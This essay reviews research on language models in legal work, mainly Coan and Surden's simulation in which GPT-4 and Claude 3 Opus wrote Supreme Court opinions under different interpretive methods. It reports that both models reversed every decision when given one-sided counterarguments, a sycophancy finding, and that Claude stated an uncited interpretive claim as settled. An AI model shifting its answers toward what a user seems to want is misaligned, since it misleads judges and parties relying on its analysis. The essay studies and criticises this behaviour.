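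Newer tests take account of this problem with long documents. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, score AI agents on complex legal work by an "all-pass" standard, under which mostly correct work does not count as a success. This is closer to what a client needs than an average score. But the benchmark comes from Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, and Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There's No Free Benchmark*, warn that benchmarks can be "captured, watered down, and abused". Harvey has released its benchmark openly, so outsiders can at least inspect it.

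Surden's advice assumes that the user can recognize a legal mistake, but he also hopes AI will help people who have no lawyer. He told CU Boulder that an estimated 80% of Americans with a civil legal matter cannot afford an attorney or do not have access to one. A tenant facing eviction can paste a lease into a model and ask for a summary, which is among the most reliable uses of these models. But the tenant may not know which state law to add, or notice that the model has left out a deadline. A fair test of this use would compare the model with the help such people get now, which is often none. Schwarcz's trial does not make that comparison.

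### Forecasting and regulation

Surden's views on policy follow from his distrust of forecasts. In the Colorado Law keynote, he says that one can reliably project known technology only one or two years ahead, and only in general terms. He invites his audience to doubt anyone who describes AI's detailed effects beyond two or three years, whether they predict abundance or ruin. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Well*, a March keynote, Surden (2026) allows one to three years in one place and three to five in another. He distinguishes more firmly between forecasts of technical trends, which can be reliable, and forecasts of their effects on jobs and society.

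Surden cites two forecasters who predicted a trend correctly but misjudged its effect. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes foresaw large gains in productivity but expected them to bring a 15-hour working week. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. According to Surden, AI is now better than radiologists at spotting many conditions, yet demand for radiologists has grown because reading images is only part of the job. Two examples are too few to show how often such forecasts fail, and Surden acknowledges that technology did eliminate the job of telephone switchboard operator.

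Surden applies the same reasoning to lawyers. If AI cuts the cost of contract analysis by 90%, clients might ask for ten times as many analyses rather than use 90% fewer lawyers. Assuming the saving comes from lawyers' time, the amount of work for them would then stay the same, and demand would have to grow more than tenfold to create jobs. Surden uses the example only to show that cheaper work need not mean fewer lawyers.

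In 2024, Surden expected that AI agents, which receive a goal and plan the steps themselves, would soon become more common, and that models would accept much longer inputs and check their work before answering. All three have happened, and by late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But he predicted only the direction of change, and said that nobody could know how much better the systems would get. His 2026 rule of thumb, an improvement of about 10% a year on many knowledge tasks, compounds to 33% over three years. Such an average would not have prepared anyone for the single year in which models went from drafting incoherent legal motions to drafting usable ones.

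That year is the main difficulty for his approach. By his own estimate, it brought progress that most researchers had expected to take five to ten years. Anyone who projected known trends in early 2022 would have missed it, and a legislature that waits for a change to appear before drafting a law may need years to respond. Surden can fairly reply that long-range forecasters did not reliably predict it either. In 2026 he also recommended planning for a wide "menu" of scenarios, which partly answers the objection because a government can prepare for a sudden jump without predicting its date.

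Surden told CU Boulder in 2025 that governments should be cautious about regulating too early to address problems that may never arise. He favored continual information gathering and monitoring. The Lindell case gives this position some support, because the judge could penalize the lawyers under existing court rules, without a new law on AI. But those errors were in a public filing, where a judge and opposing lawyers could find them. If a tenant misses a hearing because of bad advice from a model, there may be no record that AI was involved.

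Monitoring works only if someone collects the evidence in time. Surden notes that electronic legal research took about 30 years to become commonplace. That pace would leave plenty of time, but courts are adopting language models faster. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), judges in His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service already have access to Microsoft Copilot, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. The foundation finds that the use of AI in the justice system is "materially outpacing" independent evidence about its effects on the people the system serves. A government that follows Surden's advice would therefore have to fund studies of these tools now, before it knows whether they need new rules.

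## Language models in constitutional judging

Judges can ask a language model what the Constitution means. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), Coan and Surden illustrate the risk of relying on the answer with the Third Amendment, which forbids the government to quarter soldiers in private houses in peacetime without the owner's consent. They asked two models whether it also bars Colorado's governor from moving into someone's house without permission. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered no, because a governor is not a soldier, but added that other laws probably would. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered yes, because the amendment protects homes from any agent of the government. Both answers were fluent and confident. In his 2024 keynote, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, Surden calls this "our first AI circuit split", a reference to disagreements between federal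 appeals courts.

Each answer depended on choices the prompt left open, including whether the text or its purpose controls, whether "soldier" has its original or present meaning, and whether the practical effects of a broad reading matter. Judges normally make these choices themselves and defend them in a written opinion, but neither model's answer identified them as choices.

Coan and Surden regard neither answer as straightforwardly wrong. That is slightly generous to Claude, which stated as fact that the amendment "has been interpreted to apply to any agent of the government" without citing a case. A lawyer can argue for the broad reading, but whether courts have adopted it can be checked.

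### Formalism and realism

How much these hidden choices matter depends on how much choice the law leaves. Formalists think that law largely determines how cases come out, and that judges should keep their own values out of the rest. Realists think that judges often have to choose between values, and many consider this a good thing. Surden puts legal questions on a spectrum between the two views, as he had already argued in 2011. A filing deadline or an age limit usually produces one answer, but a dispute over abortion may have several legally plausible answers, and the judge has to pick one. A chatbot replies to both kinds of question in the same assured tone, which makes a question with several plausible answers look as if it has only one.

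Constitutional law has many questions of the second kind. The text is old and often vague, and amending it takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so a Supreme Court ruling on its meaning is very hard to undo. This is why many formalists favor originalism, the view that judges should follow the meaning the text had for the public when it was adopted. The most influential defense of originalism is that it stops unelected judges from imposing their own politics. An originalist who accepts this defense should be strongly attracted to a machine that recovered original meaning accurately and applied it without bias.

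Realists in this field mostly call themselves living constitutionalists. They reply that historical evidence is often insufficient and that judges' votes correlate strongly with their politics anyway. They also argue that choosing originalism over another method is a moral and political decision that historical evidence cannot settle.

### The simulation

Coan and Surden tested what difference the method makes by asking GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus two questions from recent Supreme Court cases. The question from *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) was whether all bans on elective abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb, are unconstitutional. The question from *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) was whether to overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a 2003 decision that let universities consider race in admissions.

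Each prompt told the model to write a three-page opinion as a Supreme Court Justice, under the law as it stood on June 1, 2022, and to begin with a yes or no. One version named no method. Another asked for a liberal, living-constitutionalist approach like that of Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. A third simply committed the model to original public meaning. The last described originalism at length. It said that original meaning settles a question only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognized it, and that otherwise judges may consider precedent, prudence and moral reasoning. According to the article's tables, both models answered as follows:

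| Method in the prompt | Are all pre-viability bans unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule *Grutter*? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | Yes |

When given no interpretive method, the models followed the precedents of the time. Adding a short phrase about original meaning reversed both outcomes, so that they matched what the Court decided.

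The article's table and text conflict over the long originalist prompt. In the table, both models overrule *Grutter*, but according to the text, they found the original meaning indeterminate on both questions and followed precedent. Coan and Surden do not reproduce the opinions, so a reader cannot tell which is right. The longer description of originalism changed only the abortion answer if the table is correct, but both answers if the text is. Either way, the two descriptions of originalism led to opposite results on abortion.

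Coan and Surden call the simulation illustrative and "not a robust experiment". They write that a better one would include the parties' briefs and hundreds or thousands of queries. Still, the models' agreement on all eight answers is unlikely to be luck. If both models had the same usual answer to each question but gave it only 80% of the time, they would match on any one question 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and on all eight about 5% of the time. The models may have disagreed about the governor because far fewer people have written about the Third Amendment than about abortion.

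The originalist answers on affirmative action are odd, because a fairly strong academic consensus holds that the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment permits it. Coan and Surden suggest that the models had picked up a correlation between originalism and political conservatism. Alternatively, the models may have been repeating the justices' opinions despite the 2022 date in the prompt, if their training text included the two Supreme Court decisions, which were both public by 2024.

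Coan and Surden then presented standard counterarguments to each answer and told the model to write its decision again. The most troubling result was that both models reversed themselves in all eight cases. For example, Coan and Surden told ChatGPT, in its role as a liberal justice, that the Constitution never mentions abortion and that most states outlawed it when the Fourteenth Amendment was adopted. ChatGPT reversed its decision at once, although Brennan and Marshall, the justices it was imitating, knew those arguments when they joined the majority in *Roe v. Wade*.

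Coan and Surden attribute the reversals to sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user seems to want. A judge may properly change course after hearing a better argument, but these models moved from yes to no and from no to yes, even when the prompt had committed them to a method, so the outcome depended on who spoke last. It is less clear how much of this was sycophancy, because the follow-up gave only one side and ended with an instruction to rewrite the decision, which a model could take as a request to change it. Coan and Surden could have checked this by also asking the models to reconsider without new arguments, or with bad ones.

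### Conservation of judgment

Coan and Surden draw a general conclusion, which they call the law of conservation of judgment. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Deciding a hard constitutional case requires value judgments, including the choice of a method.
2. A model's answer depends on the same judgments. The user makes some of them in the prompt, and the model's training and built-in randomness settle the others.
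3. Leaving them to the model is also a choice, and someone has to justify it.
4. So using a model moves value judgments to another stage or person and does not remove them.

The second step is easy to underestimate. Suppose a judge asks a model whether the original Constitution gave Congress a general power to solve national problems or only the powers listed in the text. The question omits a third possibility, that Congress also has implied powers, and the model may not add it. The judge could have the model frame the question from the parties' briefs, but would still have to decide how to ask for that. Someone or something must also determine how clear the evidence has to be and which side loses if it is evenly balanced.

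These premises show that some judgment remains. But "conservation" suggests that the amount of judgment stays the same, as the amount of energy does in physics. Coan and Surden admit that the analogy is rough and that normative judgment is hard to measure. Without a measure, their argument doesn't rule out a reduction in judgment.

A court system could announce in advance one model, one prompt and one rule for combining repeated answers, and use them in every case of a certain type. The people who wrote this protocol would still have made value judgments, so the conclusion above would hold, but each judge would have much less discretion. Without the protocol, a judge who can word ten details of a prompt in two ways each could try 1,024 versions and keep one that gives the answer they prefer. Similarly, legislators choose a speed limit of 65 miles per hour for debatable reasons, but police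 officers then no longer have to decide what speed is reasonable.

This is a real gap, because the originalists whom Coan and Surden are answering generally want judges to exercise as little judgment as possible, not to eliminate it entirely. They could therefore accept all four steps and still favor the protocol. Coan and Surden allow that judgment can become more dispersed or more concentrated. They could reply that the protocol concentrates it in a few people, whose mistakes would then affect every case, and that lawyers would learn to write briefs that sway the model. Whether this is worse than leaving discretion with many separate judges is another value judgment, but the public could debate it before any particular case depended on it.

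### Judge Newsom and ordinary meaning

The best-known experiments by a sitting judge are more modest. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, although the point did not decide the case, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026). Later that year he asked several models what "physically restrained" means and compared their answers. He described both experiments in concurrences, which add a judge's separate views to the court's ruling. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) builds on Newsom's suggestion that what many answers share may reveal a "common core" of ordinary meaning. On this approach, the variation between answers is part of the evidence.

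Others would go further, and *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) sets out their case before rejecting it. They argue that models draw on vast amounts of everyday language, cost little to run, and may avoid some of the bias of human judges. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman think models can already interpret many contracts well enough to assist courts. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky has given Claude entire case files and had it write the judicial opinions.

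Language models should be better suited to questions of ordinary meaning than to *Dobbs*, since how people use a word is a question of fact. On Surden's 2014 thesis, software with no experience of gardens could still be a good proxy for how English speakers use "landscaping". Catanzaro, in *The Dead Law Theory*, objects that models manipulate symbols without access to their meaning, so that machine interpretation is a "category error" however reliable it becomes. That objection goes too far if the judge only wants to know how ordinary people would answer the question, since courts can learn from a table of survey results, which has no access to meaning either.

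But a model's answers are a useful proxy for ordinary meaning only if they match people's, and the evidence that they do is poor. Grimmelmann and colleagues re-examined the proponents' own examples and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt often changed the result enough to alter the outcome of a case. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that models reached very different conclusions when the format of a question changed, and that their answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. In 2025 the law professor Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to ChatGPT, each reworded 2,000 times, and found that the answers varied with the wording. One query is therefore weak evidence of ordinary meaning. Newsom had proposed models only as one tool among many, and speakers at a panel reported by Harvard Law School agreed that judges should not hand their decisions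 over to a model.

### Models compared with judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, while sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and law students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled the model.

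Posner and Saran (2025) report in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that prompting made no difference. They told GPT-4o to consider sympathy and asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but it acknowledged the sympathetic facts and dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This account comes from a summary that they had Claude draft and then edited.

This seems to contradict Coan and Surden, who changed outcomes with a phrase in the prompt. The most likely explanation is that their prompts switched between recognized legal methods, whereas Posner and Saran wanted the model to give weight to something that judges rarely admit to considering in their opinions. It may be easy to change which legal argument a model favors but hard to change what it treats as a legal argument. If so, a "formalist" model protects less against a judge's politics than the name suggests, because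 both sides in a hard constitutional case have recognized legal arguments.

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a further experiment on choice of law, the rules for deciding which jurisdiction's law applies. Models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. This is a strong argument for using models on rule-bound questions. Posner still prefers a person in close cases, saying, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

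*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, found that every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. It concludes that models can sentence more accurately, but the comparison favors any method that stays near the middle. If four judges impose 2, 4, 6 and 8 years, the average is 5 years, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 2 years. A program that always answers 4.5 years, regardless of the case, differs from it by only half a year. The result does suggest that models could reduce disparities between judges, which is valuable if the average sentence is fair.

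None of these studies tests whether models still back down when challenged. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, examine this in models that grade the output of other AI systems, and find that challenging a decision after it is made is a distinct cause of failure. Their measure combines how easily a decision reverses with the effect of pushing in each direction, a safeguard the 2024 simulation lacked. But their graders were not deciding constitutional cases. The eight reversals are good evidence about GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but those models are now several generations old, so the result is only a reason to test current ones.

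### Advice to judges

Coan and Surden want judges to acquire AI literacy, a working knowledge of what models do well, where they fail and what influences their answers. They advise judges to use the most capable models and to check which one they are using, since some people dismiss the technology after trying a weak free version. They say judges, like lawyers, should also supply the relevant law, but the added text can steer the answer. The word "originalist" may push a model toward originalism even in a sentence that downplays that approach. Some products also keep information from earlier sessions, so a judge who often asks originalist questions may start getting originalist answers without requesting them.

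To catch such effects, Coan and Surden recommend asking each question in several ways. If the answers agree, the wording is probably not affecting the result, but if they differ, the question is open and the judge still has to decide it. They also suggest that judges request competing views and have the model list its legal, policy and value assumptions. When Coan and Surden asked ChatGPT for different perspectives on the governor question, it offered textualist, originalist, structural, privacy and federalism readings. Such a list can alert a judge to a choice, but it is not a record of how the model reached its answer, because models' explanations of themselves are unreliable.

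The last piece of advice is to use models only for suitable tasks and in suitable courts. Using them for research, summaries and criticism of a draft raises few new problems. Supreme Court justices, who decide fewer than 70 cases a year with four clerks each, could very likely outperform the models of 2024 on most focused constitutional questions, but a trial judge with dozens of pending motions might not. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, a shorter version of their argument, Coan and Surden (2024) add that models might eventually help courts process routine constitutional questions, with careful oversight and a sound way of deciding which questions are routine. Deciding that is difficult, because the governor question looks routine, and a judge who put it to only one model would have had little reason to think otherwise.
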